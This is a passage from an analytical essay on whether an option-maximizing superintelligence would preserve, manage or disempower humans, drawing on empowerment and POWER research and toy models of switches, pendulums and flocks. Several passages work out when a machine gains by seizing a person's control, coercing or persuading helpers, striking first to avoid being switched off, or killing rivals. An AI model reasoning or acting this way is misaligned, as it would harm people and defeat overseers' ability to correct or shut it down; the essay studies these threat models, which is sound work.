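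The machine might also keep only a small living population. Musk told Patel that many copies of the same robot would add little variety. By the same reasoning, the machine may not need eight billion people if a few million would supply most of the novelty. Nobody knows how many people that would take. Rare talents are a reason to keep a larger population, but a machine that could edit genes or choose who has children might produce such talents on purpose.

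### Whether novelty requires freedom

Coercion can suppress novelty. Someone forced down one path can't explore the others, and people who see this happen may avoid anything that might get them treated the same way. A machine that seeks new ideas from people therefore has a reason to leave much of their daily life alone.

But inventing things requires only some kinds of freedom. A composer needs time, an instrument and permission to write strange music, but doesn't need a say in how resources in space are divided. In Bales's terms, the argument counts against incapacitation much more than against disenfranchisement. Discovery can even continue under severe repression, as it did among the Soviet and Nazi physicists whom Patel mentioned to Musk. The Nazis also drove many of Germany's best physicists abroad, so repression does lose some discoveries, but a machine might accept that loss in return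 for security.

Free people could threaten a superintelligence by building a rival AI, or threaten everyone by engineering a virus. *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* predicts that an AI that depends on people would stop nuclear proliferation and dangerous virus research, if necessary by deception, coercion or sabotage. It compares the AI's relationship with people to farming, in which people feed and breed the animals they need. One commenter replied that such relationships are often horrific for the animals, citing farms that grind up newly hatched male chicks because they will never lay eggs. Farming shows that being useful can keep a species numerous without giving its members any control.

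*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that factory-farmed animals suffer because people extract something valuable from them, whereas a superintelligence with mature technology would have no use for people and so no such reason to treat them badly. If so, being useful could harm people as well as protect them, because a superintelligence that needed their novelty might manage them to get more of it.

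An AI that kept humans might also alter them. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that conservationists care more about pandas than about giant earwigs. Many people would gladly change the parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly keep a version without music or loneliness.

### The cost of keeping people

People might not need to be very useful to be worth keeping if keeping them takes almost no resources. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with a shell to collect its energy. Leaving a hole so that sunlight still reaches Earth would reduce the energy collected by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion.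 Arnault has no reason to give the money, even though the amount is tiny for him.

But rich people do pay for things they care about. A comment under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* mentions that Jeff Bezos had engines from the Apollo 11 rocket raised from the seabed. The post's forecast that people will survive depends on AIs caring about them at least slightly, and the post suggests that training on human writing might make AIs care.

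A pure option-maximizer would value people only for the options they add. It would compare these with the options it could get from the resources people use, which could be many even if people use only a tiny share of the total. If its sensor includes its own computer memory, every extra bit it can write to within its horizon adds one bit of empowerment, so a one-terabyte drive would add 8 trillion bits. To be worth keeping, people would have to add more empowerment than all the drives the machine could build and run with the resources they use.

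Sparing Earth would also require a much larger relative sacrifice at the beginning. A superintelligence would probably start with nearly all its mines, factories and power stations on Earth, so it would have to hold back almost everywhere it could build. Redwood Research warns that industrial expansion would kill people by default, for example by taking apart the biosphere for energy and materials. The AI would prevent this only if it cared enough about keeping people alive to make the sacrifice.

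A machine with a long horizon might see keeping humans as a short delay before it expands into space. Schmidhuber points out that space is friendly to suitably designed robots and has far more resources than the biosphere, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. A machine with a short horizon might have only Earth's resources to use.

### The risk of replacing people

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the blogger apxhard gives a reason other than novelty for keeping people. An AI needs power stations, cooling water and chip factories, which depend on many other things, down to a single cobalt mine in Congo. No AI could map this whole system, so it couldn't be sure that robots would keep everything running without people. Replacing everyone at once would risk its existence on a plan it couldn't test, so it would be safer to keep people happy and avoid provoking them.

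This is a strong argument against a sudden attack by an AI that still depends on people. As noted earlier, destruction is hard to undo, and the AI might unknowingly destroy something it needs. But the AI could replace people gradually. It could build one robot-run factory beside a human-run one, compare them for ten years, and then build another, continuing until it no longer needed people. It could test and reverse each step, and people might welcome the cheaper goods.

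Human workers also pose risks to an AI, since they can go on strike, start wars or build competing AIs. Apxhard thinks an AI that can't keep people content is unlikely to do better in a conflict with them. That may be true while people run the factories, but it becomes less plausible as robots replace them. People can also be content without being free, and an AI might keep them content through entertainment and persuasion while taking over every important decision.

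### What follows if the premises are true

If living people produce something valuable that a superintelligence can't get any other way, it would have a reason to prevent their extinction and to let them think, experiment and disagree. It would still have no reason to let them shut it down, build a rival or decide what happens to the rest of the solar system. Musk similarly told Patel that he expects a curious AI to want humanity to continue, but doesn't expect people to control something vastly more intelligent than they are.

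A superintelligence that kept humans as a source of novelty wouldn't protect everyone equally. A person with severe dementia may never invent anything again, and a village that wants to live exactly as earlier generations did may add little that is new. The superintelligence might neglect the person and push the village to change, though it might still spare them to avoid frightening or angering the people whose ideas it wanted. Even those people would be safe only until it found a better source of ideas, and it would have good reason to keep looking for one.

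## A machine and a person sharing two switches

A small model shows how much the answer depends on what a machine counts as an option. The model is only an illustration and doesn't come from a published study. A machine controls switch X, which has 4 positions, and a person controls switch Y, which has 8. If the machine took over Y, it would know how to reach only 4 of those 8 positions. A state is a pair of positions, such as X at 3 and Y at 7.

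The closest published setup is in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, where Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv studied two agents that act once, simultaneously, on a shared environment. They call a situation "non-interfering" if each agent's action affects a separate part of the result. The two-switch example starts out non-interfering.

### Freedom, seizure and help

While the person sets Y freely, the machine can choose among the 4 positions of X, so it has log2 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. The person can choose among the 8 positions of Y, which gives them log2 8 = 3 bits. The world has 4 × 8 = 32 possible states, or 5 bits, and together they control all 5 bits.

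If the machine seizes Y, it can bring about 4 × 4 = 16 states, so it has 4 bits. The person has zero bits, and the other 16 states can no longer happen.

A machine that maximizes its own options would seize switch Y and gain 2 bits. One that maximizes world possibilities would leave the person alone, because seizing Y halves the number of possible states. But replacing the person with a motor that jolted Y into random positions would meet that machine's goal equally well.

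Now suppose the person sets Y wherever the machine asks. The machine can then bring about all 32 states, so it has 5 bits, one more than it would get by seizing Y. Even a completely selfish machine would keep the person as a helper, because they can reach four positions that the machine can't.

The number of options the person keeps depends on whether they could refuse. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the original measure, from effective empowerment, which is how much information an agent's actual behaviour carries into the future. A person who always obeys but could refuse still has 3 bits of potential empowerment.

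The machine's 5 bits and the person's 3 add up to more than the 5 bits in the world because we calculate the machine's score as if the person will obey, and the person's score as if they might not. They can't both use all their options at once. The positions of Y still carry 3 bits, but all of them come from the machine's requests. Capdepuy and colleagues use a measure that leaves out information both agents got from a common source. By that measure, the obedient person contributes nothing of their own.

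Potential and effective empowerment can differ widely. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result. If the agent used them all equally often, its actions would convey only about 0.08 bits. Its empowerment is one bit, because it could choose the unusual action half the time. A person with 100 buttons, of which one stops the machine and the rest do nothing, also has one bit of empowerment, even if they never press the working button.

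### How unreliable a helper can be

Suppose the helper ignores the machine's request a fraction r of the time and sets Y at random instead. A random setting still matches the request one time in eight. The requested position therefore comes up with probability 1 − 7r/8, and each of the other seven with probability r/8. The uncertainty about Y that remains once the request is known is

H(r) = −(1 − 7r/8) log2(1 − 7r/8) − 7 × (r/8) log2(r/8)

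and the machine has 2 + 3 − H(r) bits.

If r = 0.2, the requested position comes up 82.5% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. H is then 0.23 + 0.93 = 1.16 bits, which leaves the machine with 3.84 bits, slightly less than the 4 it would get by seizing Y. Seizing Y gives the machine more once r exceeds about 0.165, the point at which the helper's unreliability reduces the machine's total by one bit.

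The machine would gain 1.16 bits if the helper became perfectly reliable, so it would have a reason to use rewards, persuasion or threats as an alternative to seizure.

The machine needs the person to be predictable, but not necessarily obedient. If the person always set Y one position higher than requested, and moved it to 1 when asked for 8, the machine could adjust its requests and would still have 5 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result, that relabelling outcomes doesn't change how much an observer can learn from them about a person's goal, even if the person then never gets what they want.

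### A person who gets in the way

A person can also interfere with the machine's own switch. Suppose the person overrides the machine half the time and sets X at random. The position the machine chose then comes up 62.5% of the time, and each of the other three comes up 12.5% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.42 + 1.13 = 1.55 bits, so the machine's control of X falls from 2 bits to 0.45.

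This gives the machine a much stronger motive to disempower the person. Seizing Y and locking the person out of X would now gain it 3.55 bits, compared with 2 bits if the person had left X alone.

The person gains much less from this struggle than the machine loses. If the person uses their overrides to put X where they want it, while the machine chooses positions they can't predict, the same calculation gives them 0.45 bits of control over X. Together the two control only 0.9 of the 2 bits, and nobody controls the rest, even though every position remains possible.

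| Arrangement | Machine's options | Person's options | Possible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person sets Y freely | 2 bits | 3 bits | 32 |
| Machine seizes Y | 4 bits | 0 bits | 16 |
| Person sets Y as asked, but could refuse | 5 bits | 3 bits | 32 |
| Person ignores 20% of requests | 3.84 bits | 3 bits | 32 |
| Person sets Y and overrides X half the time | 0.45 bits | 3.45 bits | 32 |

The machine could also deal with interference by predicting it. One of the cases that Capdepuy and colleagues analyse works like a hallway light with a switch at each end, where flipping either switch changes the light. If the person flips theirs at random and the machine can't predict the flips, the machine has no control over the light. If it can predict them, it has one bit of control. A machine that predicted every flip could cancel it with one of its own, leaving the person with a working switch but no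 influence over the light.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats the actions of all other agents as noise that limits what each agent can control. But some interference can increase empowerment. In *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv put two agents on a grid of 64 cells, where neither could move into space the other occupied. Empowerment rose as the researchers made the agents' bodies larger, and fell only when the agents collided most of the time. It also rose when each agent's sensor gave more information about the other's position.

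The differences were tiny, since all the scores were below about 0.02 bits. A likely explanation is that blocking someone influences where they end up, which counts if the agent can see them. A machine might therefore value having people around partly because it can push them about.

### How far ahead the machine looks

Suppose seizing Y takes d steps and setting the switches takes one more. At each step, the machine chooses the next situation from which it could bring about the most states within its horizon of n steps.

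If n is less than d, the machine never has a reason to start seizing Y. Suppose seizing Y takes 10 steps. After the first step, the machine needs 9 more to finish and one to set the switch. If it looks only 9 steps ahead, setting Y falls beyond its horizon, so its score stays at 2 bits. With a horizon of 10 steps, the first step raises its score from 2 bits to 4, so it begins.

A longer horizon removes the urgency to seize Y. A machine that looks 11 steps ahead can seize and use Y within its horizon, so it has at least 4 bits before it acts. It can wait as long as it will still be able to seize Y later.

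If seizure is permanent and the state includes who holds Y, the machine has a reason not to complete the seizure, similar to the reason the valley was left dry. Before the last step, it can choose among 16 futures in which it holds Y and 4 in which the person does, for a score of 4.32 bits. Completing the seizure would reduce the score to 4 bits. The person would keep the switch, but only because the machine could take it at any time. If the person had more than about a 14% chance of putting Y permanently out of reach, a machine that averaged its score over the possible outcomes would score higher by seizing Y now.

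A longer horizon also gives the machine time to learn. Once it can reach all 8 positions of Y, seizure gives it 5 bits, so a perfect helper has no advantage and an unreliable one is worse than none. The machine's tolerance for unreliability falls well before that. It can accept a helper who ignores up to 16.5% of its requests when it knows 4 positions, about 5.5% when it knows 6, and about 2.2% when it knows 7.

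People who can do many things that the machine can't are safer. If Y had 16 positions and the machine could reach only 4 of them, it would keep a helper who ignored up to about 31% of its requests. If it could learn the missing positions only by watching the person, it would have a reason to leave the person in charge of Y until it had learned them all.

### When everything can be undone

The maze in which every cell scored the same is one case of a general rule. In any finite world where the machine can stay where it is and can get from any state to any other, all starting points have the same score once its horizon is long enough for it to make any of those trips.

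If the machine can seize Y and later give it back, it can reach the same states whether the person is free or captive, so it has no reason to prefer either. Only a loss that it can't undo reduces the number of states it can reach.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove something similar for POWER, which averages over many possible goals. Instead of a fixed horizon, they use a discount rate γ, so that a reward one step later is worth γ times as much. If an agent can move in one step from either of two states to the other, without fail, then the POWER of the two states differs by at most

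(c − b)(1 − γ)

where b and c are the lowest and highest possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. If capturing and releasing someone each take ten such steps, the difference is at most 0.1. It approaches zero as γ approaches 1, which corresponds to an agent that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.

The machine's ability to stay put matters because, without it, empowerment may never settle on a long-run value. Turner and colleagues give an example where empowerment depends on whether the horizon is an even or an odd number of steps, however long it is. Suppose a traveller must cross a bridge every day between a hut and a hotel with 100 rooms. Starting from the hut, the traveller can be in any of the 100 rooms after an odd number of days, but is always back in the hut after an even number. Their empowerment therefore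 alternates between 6.6 bits and zero as the horizon grows.

Researchers trying to stop AI systems from causing unwanted side effects have encountered the same issue. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) discusses a penalty for making an earlier situation harder to return to. This penalty applies to irreversible changes, but it applies to reversible ones only if it counts how long the return takes. Otherwise, a machine could lock someone up without penalty, as long as it could restore the earlier situation completely.

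Another flaw in this simple penalty is that any irreversible change triggers the maximum. Once a robot had broken a cup, the penalty would give it no further reason not to burn down the house. The paper therefore proposes measuring the average loss of access to all states. For the two switches, permanently losing half of the 32 states would count as a loss of 0.5, provided the measure includes states that only the person can bring about.

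An irreversible act can still add options, as flooding the valley did. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, because that would reduce its options. But breaking the vase wouldn't give the robot control of anything new, whereas seizing a switch would. Suppose the machine must decide once and for all whether to seize switch Y or leave it with someone who never moves it. The machine could remain indefinitely in any of 16 combinations if it seizes Y, but only 4 if it doesn't. Under most of the goals it might have, an agent that maximizes its average long-run reward would do at least as well by seizing Y as by leaving it.

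In the same paper, Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they add that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER leads an agent to disempower others.

### What the machine counts as a state

All these results assume that the machine's description of the world includes Y. If the description includes only X, the machine has 2 bits whether the person sets Y freely, obeys the machine or loses the switch, so it gains nothing by seizing Y or by leaving it to the person.

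This indifference leaves the person with very little protection. If the machine could use parts from Y to give X a fifth position, it would have log2 5 = 2.32 bits. By its own measure, it would gain 0.32 bits and lose nothing.

A coarse description can also make the person's abilities worthless to the machine. Suppose the description records only which pair of positions Y is in: 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 or 7–8. If the machine can move Y to positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, it can produce all four pairs without help. Seizing Y and having a perfect helper are then worth 4 bits each. The person can still move Y to four positions that the machine can't reach, but the description doesn't distinguish them from the four it can.

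Describing the switches in more detail could make matters worse. Suppose the machine, once it held Y, could set the switch's handle to any of 100 slightly different angles within each position, but the person couldn't do this on request. If the description included the angle, seizing Y would give the machine 4 × 4 × 100 = 1,600 states, or 10.64 bits, far more than the 5 bits it could get from the helper, even if nobody had any use for the angles. Ji and colleagues prove that when states vary continuously, a situation can have unlimited empowerment and still be almost useless for adapting to a new task.

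The description could even include the machine's memory. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent that senses every action it has taken can tell all its possible action sequences apart, so every situation gets the same score. A machine like this could satisfy its drive by pressing buttons that aren't connected to anything. It would have no reason to take or protect the person's switch.

### Bargaining, resistance and growth

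The model leaves out bargaining, which could help the person. They could offer to follow the machine's requests on four days out of five and announce in advance which day they were keeping for themselves. The machine would have 5 bits on the days they helped and 2 on the others, for an average of 4.4, which is more than it would have by seizing Y. If they instead ignored 20% of requests without warning, the machine would have only 3.84 bits and would do better to seize Y. By announcing their free days, the person could keep up to one day in three. But the machine would have reason to honour the deal only until it learned more positions of Y.

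The model also assumes that seizure always succeeds. Suppose the person can resist, and a failed attempt ends with the machine switched off, with zero bits. If the machine averages its score over success and failure, it will try to seize Y from someone who doesn't help it whenever its chance of success is above 50%, but from the helper who ignores 20% of requests only if that chance is above 96%. Resistance therefore protects people who help the machine much better than people who just want to be left alone. If the person might switch the machine off without being provoked, the machine has a further reason to act first.

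Finally, the number of switches and positions never changes, so the helper only lets the machine use bits that the person could otherwise have used. Real cooperation can produce new possibilities. Capdepuy and colleagues computed the effect of coordination in about 1.5 million simple shared environments and found that it at most doubled the information the two agents could convey together. For two agents side by side in a corridor, each able to step left, step right or stay still, coordination raised the total only from 2.5 bits to 2.58. These calculations cover a single step, which is too short for the agents to invent anything.

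Over a longer period, the person might design a third switch with 8 positions and give it to the machine. The machine would then have 5 bits without touching Y. If seizing Y earlier would have prevented the invention, the machine would have been right to wait. But once it had the new switch, seizing Y would raise its score from 5 bits to 7. Unless it expected another invention or needed the person's help, it would again have a reason to seize Y.

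## Coupled pendulums and flocks that maximize their own control

In the two-switch model, an agent could seize control in a single move that either worked or didn't. No such move exists when bodies pull on one another, so control depends on how strong each one is. Shah, Polani, Nemenman and Tiomkin simulated such systems in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, first with two pendulums and then with a flock of 125 agents. In most runs, every agent tried to maximize its own empowerment.

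### Other agents as noise

Shah and colleagues borrowed a model from telecommunications called the interference channel, in which several radio operators transmit at once and each transmission disturbs the others. Here an agent's sequence of actions is the transmission, and its own future state is the receiver. Other agents' effects on that state count as noise.

For a single signal, and with noise that follows a bell curve, the number of bits that get through is

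½ log2(1 + S / (N + I))

where S is the power of the agent's own signal, N is the power of the ordinary noise and I is the power of the other agents' interference. If S is 15 times N and nobody interferes, the agent has ½ log2 16 = 2 bits. If another agent adds interference four times as strong as the ordinary noise, it has only 1 bit.

An agent with several channels does best by putting more power into the quieter ones. If it has 4 units of power to divide between two channels with noise levels of 1 and 3, the best split is 3 units in the quiet channel and 1 in the noisy one. If a rival then raises the noise in the first channel from 1 to 5, the best split becomes 1 unit in that channel and 3 in the other. This change creates new noise for the rival, which may adjust in turn. The researchers' program repeats these adjustments until they become negligible. The agents have then reached a Nash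 equilibrium, where none can raise its score by changing only its own signals.

A Nash equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. Suppose two radio operators each have 10 units of power and share two frequencies, both with a noise level of 1. If both spread their power evenly, each gets 0.87 bits, and neither can do better by changing only their own allocation. If each used a different frequency, each would get 1.73 bits.

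The equilibrium only gives each agent's score in a particular situation. To choose a move, each agent picks the push that would lead to its highest-scoring next state, assuming the others do nothing in the meantime. The agents therefore account for how much others could disturb them, but they don't predict what the others will do or how they will react.

### Two pendulums joined by a tendon

Each of the two agents controls the torque, or twisting force, at the hinge of its own pendulum, and an elastic tendon joins the pendulums' tips. Each agent senses only its own pendulum's angle and has a horizon of 1.3 seconds, in steps of a hundredth of a second. An agent has a lot of control when its pendulum is upright, for the same reason as with the balanced pole described earlier. The researchers counted a pendulum as upright if it was within one radian (about 57 degrees) of vertical, so some of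 the successful pendulums may have leaned a good deal.

Shah and colleagues varied the maximum torque of each agent. When both agents pursued their own empowerment, neither ever got upright with a maximum torque below about 0.5 in the simulation's units. A much stronger agent tended to swing itself up and stay there, while the tendon constrained the weaker one. Agents of similar strength could both stand at once. Both then had high empowerment, but usually less than the dominant agent in a very unequal pair.

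The experiment shows that one agent can disempower another without having any motive to do so. Each agent's objective included only its own angle, and both had the same horizon. The weak agent lost because it had less torque. The experiment doesn't show that an agent gains by holding its partner down, because it compares pairs with different strengths, and a dominant agent's extra torque would help it in almost any position.

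Wissner-Gross and Freer's cooperating discs needed each other to reach their reward, but a strong pendulum can stand without help. The pendulums cooperated only when neither could overpower the other. A superintelligence would be far stronger than any person, so the unequal pairs of pendulums are more relevant.

Strength had the opposite effect when the researchers had the right-hand agent maximize the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand agent, which still maximized its own empowerment, then stood up over a much larger range of torques, including some at which it couldn't have stood up alone. Giving the right-hand agent more torque extended this range further.

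### A flock with two directions

The flock is based on the Vicsek model, which physicists use to study how birds and other moving things align. Each agent moves at a constant speed and tends to turn the way its neighbours are heading. Shah and colleagues also let each agent control its own turning and gave it a sensor that measured only its heading.

Alignment ranges from 0, where the agents' headings cancel out, to 1, where all the agents head the same way. When the agents didn't try to maximize anything, alignment approached 1 and their average empowerment fell steadily. When each agent maximized its own empowerment, alignment stayed near 0 and empowerment remained much higher. Starting from random headings, these agents still formed thin strands, and by 200 seconds they had settled into a band with two streams moving in opposite directions.

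No agent planned this pattern, and none could have imposed it, because each noticeably affected only the agents close to it. When the researchers sorted pairs of agents by distance, influence was about 700 times weaker in the second-closest group than in the closest. The pattern must have spread from neighbour to neighbour.

The pendulums suggest why opposing streams might give agents more control. An agent that flies with its neighbours is like a hanging pendulum, because they pull it back whenever it turns. An agent that flies directly against them is more like an upright pendulum, because their pull to the left and right is balanced and a small turn either way can grow into a large one.

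This would also explain what happened when the researchers chose one agent in a flock of 100 as a leader and had all the others maximize its empowerment. The leader gained empowerment and flew against the rest of the flock, which lined up in one direction and gave up its own freedom to turn.

The researchers had made the leader's empowerment the followers' only goal, so the followers did this without being forced. But an option-maximizing agent that could change what others want would have a reason to make its own empowerment their goal. A superintelligence that was good at persuasion might be able to do this to people.

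The flock in which every agent pursued its own empowerment avoided a forced consensus, but that may be only slightly more encouraging, because the agents were equally strong and each resisted only the loss of its own freedom. The 125 agents also ended up with only two main directions among them, which isn't much diversity.

Shah and colleagues suggest that groups whose members have high empowerment may also be especially easy to steer. They compare these groups to ants carrying a load together, where one ant that knows the way can redirect the whole group. If the comparison holds for people, a society could keep many options open and still be easy for a superintelligence to lead.

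### A flock that stays together

Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, simulated agents that also try to keep their options open, but these agents form a single flock and fly in the same direction. Each agent's sensor registers its view of the others instead of its own heading.

Each agent has a ring of 40 light sensors. A sensor is on only when other agents fill more than half of its part of the view. At every step the agent can continue at normal speed, slow down, speed up, or turn 15 degrees left or right. It looks four steps ahead and, like the members of Turley and Turner's flocks, assumes that the others will fly straight ahead. Each of the five moves leads to as many as 156 future positions, and the agent chooses the move whose positions offer the largest number of distinct views.

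A flock of 50 such agents scored about 0.98 on the same scale of alignment, within 1% of a typical value for starlings. The agents' objective didn't include staying together or flying in the same direction. But an agent alone on the endless plane would see the same blank view wherever it went, so by this measure it would have no options. An agent surrounded on every side would have almost as few, because all its sensors would be on. The agents settled at a density where a substantial share of the sensors were on and a substantial share were off, which allows many different patterns.

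The agents sought variety but formed an orderly flock. Charlesworth and Turner explain that the agents count only the views they could have later, however uniform the flock is now. Neighbours that fly in the same direction stay close, so an agent can keep changing its position among them.

This depended on how far ahead the agents looked. Agents in a flock of 50 broke away more and more often when they looked fewer than four steps ahead. Larger groups that started out too scattered or disordered split into several flocks, because the agents didn't look far enough ahead to foresee the benefits of a single flock. So an agent may leave a group that it would value if it looked further ahead.

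The agents also avoided collisions, which were typically 100 to 1,000 times rarer than in a comparison without this behaviour. Their bodies could pass through each other unharmed, but the researchers had each agent disregard any future that followed a collision, so a collision would have reduced that agent's own options. A superintelligence that could run into people without losing options wouldn't have this reason to avoid them.

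Agents that count paths instead of views can also benefit from staying together. In *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), Mann and Garnett found that agents in an abstract model could often maximize the entropy of their future paths by staying in a group.

### What the sensor covers

The two flocks differ in more than their sensors. For example, Shah and colleagues' agents are pulled toward their neighbours' heading, while Charlesworth and Turner's agents affect one another only by being seen. Comparing the flocks therefore can't prove that the sensors caused the difference in results.

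In a cleaner test, described in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated ant in a walled arena with a ball. When the sensor covered all 42 quantities describing the ant and the ball, the ant walked to the centre of the arena, where it had the most room to move. When the sensor covered only the ball's position, the ant went to the ball and learned to kick it in different directions. The two cases differed only in which part of the future counted toward the ant's score, since the ant had the same body in both and could perceive the whole arena while choosing its actions.

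Including people in a superintelligence's sensor could therefore give it a reason to seek them out, but this wouldn't necessarily be good for them. The ant became interested in the ball because it could push the ball around. The agents in the cohesive flock treated their neighbours more gently, but had no way to push them.

An agent's sensor can also affect how many other agents it is better off with. In one of their 2007 experiments, Capdepuy and colleagues placed different numbers of agents on a grid, where they moved at random and sensed how crowded their surroundings were. Empowerment was highest at an intermediate density, because agents with too few neighbours had little to sense and agents with too many could hardly move. When the researchers let the agents adapt their actions to what they sensed, the density that gave the most empowerment depended on the sensor's range. An agent like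 this might value having others nearby and still have a reason to reduce their number when there are too many.

In another experiment, 1,000 agents on a grid of 10,000 cells moved toward whatever surroundings had given them the most empowerment so far. They formed dense clusters, some ringed by other agents, and pulsing patterns. None of these structures lasted, because the agents kept updating their estimates as the world changed. An arrangement that suits every agent at one moment may therefore be a poor guide to their later behavior.

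### Mirrors and echoes

Some sensors are too easy for an agent to control. Jacob Cannell's 2022 post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points out that an agent in a world of text could score highly by using a command that repeats whatever it types. It would gain 50 bits of control over what it reads next by typing ten characters from an alphabet of 32, without affecting anything else. In a three-dimensional world, an agent could do the same by moving in front of a mirror. An AI with access to its own hardware might connect its outputs directly to its inputs.

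Cannell's solution is to count the states of the world that the AI can bring about, according to its own model, instead of what it will perceive. The mirror image would then be only a small part of the count. But the AI could still score highly by controlling trivial parts of the world, such as the hard drives mentioned earlier.

Ji and colleagues ran into this problem. When they scored the ant on all 42 quantities, the ant trained with one version of their method learned tiny movements that earned a high score without any meaningful behaviour. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, they limited the sensor to the agent's inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent could have gained empowerment by learning to control these precisely, including by lowering its own health. In both environments, people had to decide which kinds of control were worth having.

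Another difficulty, Cannell notes, is that an agent may be able to do something in principle without being able to work out how. Some strings of characters you could type today would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Channel capacity counts this money as already within your reach, although you have no practical way to find the right strings. Cannell proposes counting only what an agent could realistically do with its limited computing power.

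He expects powerful AIs to overcome such problems anyway, so he doubts the problems matter much for safety. But the solution could make a selfish machine more dangerous. A machine that had found a good enough echo might have little reason to control people, except to protect and expand its equipment. If it counts states of the world instead, it has a direct reason to control the things people also want to control.

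### From pendulums to people

The tendon is a simple case of a shared bottleneck. Capdepuy and colleagues (2012) describe the environment as a "choke point" that every agent's actions must pass through. Usually, only one agent at a time can have as much influence as it would have if the others didn't interfere.

One of their examples works like a vote between two voters, with a coin toss to settle disagreements. Suppose the voters are a machine and a person. If the person votes at random, the machine has 0.19 bits of control over the result. If the person always votes the same way, the machine has 0.32 bits. If the machine casts both votes, it has 1 bit. As with the two switches, the machine gains control when the person is predictable, but it gains much more if it takes the person's vote or can tell them how to use it. The two could also take turns, with one choosing how to vote while the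 other keeps its vote fixed, but a machine that could take both votes would have no reason to take turns.

Moving apart can be a better way to avoid interference than coordinating. In the corridor described earlier, coordination barely helped two agents standing side by side. With two empty cells between them, their total was 3.17 bits instead of 2.5, because neither could block the other. A superintelligence might also gain more from moving to places where people aren't in its way than from coordinating with them. Capdepuy and colleagues note that moving apart may not be possible or preferable in some environments. A machine that still depended on Earth couldn't leave yet, and if it was strong enough, it could push people aside instead.

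These simulations leave out much of what a superintelligence could do. Unlike the pendulums, it could anticipate others' plans, which might help it find an arrangement that suited everyone or disable people before they began to resist. People could also try to bargain, whereas the weaker pendulum had nothing to trade and no way to commit to holding still.

The agents' strengths were fixed, too, and neither pendulum could cut the tendon or destroy the other. A superintelligence might be able to weaken people, kill them, or stop depending on what it shares with them. Killing a rival would remove its interference, which in the earlier calculation would raise the survivor's score from 1 bit to 2. Disarming the rival or moving away could have the same effect, so the formula alone gives no reason to prefer killing. The choice would depend on which option was easiest and what else the machine would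 lose.

In Crafter, where killing was possible, Ji and colleagues found that their agent learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons, because dying would have left it with no empowerment. It also gathered materials, made tools and, early in training, built a shelter out of plants and crafting tables. The zombies and skeletons threatened the agent and couldn't make peace with it, so the result is weak evidence of how it would have treated harmless neighbours. People would be harmless to a superintelligence only if they couldn't switch it off or build a rival.

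## A human and a faster-learning AI on a shared grid

The pendulums and flocks had no goal beyond gaining control. POWER, the measure by Turner and colleagues, links control to goals by averaging over many possible goals. Researchers can therefore give two agents unrelated goals and check whether positions that help one tend to hurt the other. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo did this in *Instrumental convergence* (2022) with a simulated human and a simulated AI that learns faster.

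### How POWER differs from empowerment

A goal, R, gives each state a reward. The POWER of state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over goals of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest total reward, discounted by γ at each step, that the agent can collect from s onward. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so an agent that could get a reward of 1 at every future step under every goal would have a POWER of 1.

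Suppose three hotel guests each get a reward for every hour they spend in a place, and the reward for each place is a random number between 0 and 1. The first guest is locked in one room, so their POWER is 1/2, the average of one random number. The second has two connecting rooms and can stay in the better one, so their POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. The third has a room and a balcony, but must come back inside after each hour on the balcony. If γ is close to 1, this guest's POWER is about 0.58, because they can spend at most half their time on the balcony even when it is the better place.

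The second and third guests have the same empowerment, one bit, because at any horizon each can choose to be in either of two places. The locked-in guest has zero bits of empowerment but a POWER of 1/2, because they might like the room.

Turner and colleagues give a similar example, which is like a journey with two possible stopovers and two possible destinations. One traveller can combine them freely, while for another each stopover leads to only one destination. Both have the same empowerment at every horizon, but the first has more POWER, because some goals call for a stopover and a destination that the second can't combine.

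POWER depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal were to be dead, death would have the highest POWER. POWER also assumes that the agent knows the best way to pursue each goal. Turner and colleagues describe a variant that counts only what the agent knows how to do. Again with random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent with five possible final destinations would score 1/2 if it moved at random, 3/4 if it knew how to reach three of them, and 5/6 if it knew how to reach all five. By this measure, an AI that learns faster than people gains power over the future even if nothing else changes.

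### When one player's gain is another's loss

In a research project that Turner supervised, Jacob Stavrianos extended POWER to games with several players. A player's POWER is then the best they could do against the strategies the others are actually using, averaged over the goals the player might have. Stavrianos proved a result about constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c. Chess is such a game if a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as a win for Black. The proof has four steps:

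1. Whatever the players do, their rewards add up to c, so the rewards they can expect also add up to c.
2. Each player's POWER is at least the reward they can expect, because they could always keep playing as they do now.
3. The players' POWER therefore adds up to at least c.
4. It adds up to exactly c only if nobody could do better by changing strategy, which makes the situation a Nash equilibrium.

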